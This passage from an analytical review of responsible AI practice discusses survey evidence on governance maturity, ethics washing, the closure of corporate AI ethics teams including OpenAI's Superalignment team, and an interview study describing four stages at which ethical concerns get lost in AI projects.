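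Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI, particularly an AI governance role or an audit and ethics team, had an average maturity score of 2.6, while those without one scored 1.8. McKinsey concludes that explicit ownership is important. That is plausible, but governance is one of the five things the score measures, so having an owner probably raises the score automatically. McKinsey also reports that companies investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were more mature and more likely to profit materially from AI. But large companies can afford this more easily and may differ in many other ways.

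The answers about results are the least reliable. A quarter of organisations said that responsible AI policies had reduced incidents, but the share reporting any incident stayed at 8%. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Since 8% of 500 is only 40 organisations, this rise could be due to chance.

### Ethics washing

Policies spread faster than results, and critics blame "ethics washing", in which companies adopt ethical commitments without changing their priorities or practices. The commitments win trust and may discourage regulation, and they place little burden on companies if nobody has the power to enforce them.

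Several studies in the review support the charge. Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024) described organisations that used fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Practitioners elsewhere feared that their own reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises. They often use arguments about profit to win support, but found that these tended to produce superficial compliance.

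A company can end up with empty procedures without intending to deceive anyone. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI with the sociologist Lauren Edelman's account of American anti-discrimination law. The law was vague, so employers created personnel departments and formal procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good conduct even where employers treated workers no differently. Ari Waldman later observed a similar pattern in corporate privacy work. If regulators treat a completed impact assessment as proof of care, AI companies will have the same incentive to adopt procedures without changing what they do.

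The closure of well-known teams has strengthened the critics' case. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The team had published evidence that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white people and women. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people at its peak. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company policy. Former members of the closed team said their job had been to show product designers how to apply such policies.

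Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. When OpenAI announced the team less than a year earlier, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both team leaders had resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups, and its board set up a safety and security committee.

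Closing a responsible AI team does not by itself prove ethics washing. Deng and colleagues recommend building responsible AI into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, and a company that moves its specialists into product teams can claim to be doing that. The specialists may then influence designs earlier, but they also report to managers whose success depends on launching the product. The test is whether anyone outside the product team can still delay a release, which a company can show by citing releases it has delayed.

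### Whether there is one gap to close

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people work out what a principle requires while they deal with particular data, users and technical limits, so there is often no finished principle to apply. In their view, critics of ethics washing and many advocates of better training misdescribe the problem when they assume that companies have principles and then fail to put them into practice.

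In one interview study, 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking disagreed about what responsible work required. Nearly everyone in this field wants to reduce exploitation, so a lack of ethical purpose cannot easily explain their differences. The designers of a support chatbot collected as little data as possible, because an abuser might be watching the user. They required no accounts, stored no internet addresses and added a button for leaving quickly. An intelligence specialist, who worried most about failing to find victims, wanted to combine as much data as possible. A single privacy rule would therefore have seemed sensible to the designers but obstructive to the specialist.

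Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four stages at which an ethical concern can disappear.

| Stage | How the concern disappears | Example from the interviews | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it as a problem | An investigator, asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, had nothing to add | Involving people with other knowledge when the team defines the problem |
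| Judgement | Something else outweighs it | A technology specialist said that companies had to "drive revenue first" | Recording who made the trade-off and why |
| Action | People lack money or authority, or leave the matter to others | The developer of a tool for detecting forced labour wanted to work alongside its future users but had no resources to do so | Providing resources and assigning clear duties |
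| Building it into the system | The design covers only part of it, or the tool falls out of use | Organisations stopped maintaining some tools after staff left | Giving someone long-term responsibility |

This is more useful to a manager than the general complaint that principles are not put into practice, because each stage needs a different remedy. If the lender's engineers have never thought about refusal rates among good payers, training could help. But if they have measured a gap and the head of lending can overrule them without giving a reason, training would change nothing.

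The study only partly answers the charge of ethics washing. Its interviews show that good intentions do not guarantee agreement or action, but the field was unusual in how many of its people had good intentions, so the results cannot show that failures at large technology companies are equally innocent. One commercial participant said that most companies acted only under pressure from investors, which is close to what the critics believe. The study also relies on 14 people's accounts of their own conduct, and no survivors of trafficking took part.

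The idea of a gap also remains useful when a promise is specific. An outsider can compare a promised share of computing power, or a published limit of three percentage points, with what the company delivered. A commitment to "fairness" is harder to check because it leaves a lot to interpretation.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that, for vaguer commitments, developers document the alternatives they rejected as well as the choices they made. One team in their study decided not to collect workers' photographs because the pictures could have put the workers at risk, even though frontline staff wanted photographs to tell apart people with similar names. An auditor who examined only the finished tool would find no sign that the team had considered collecting them.
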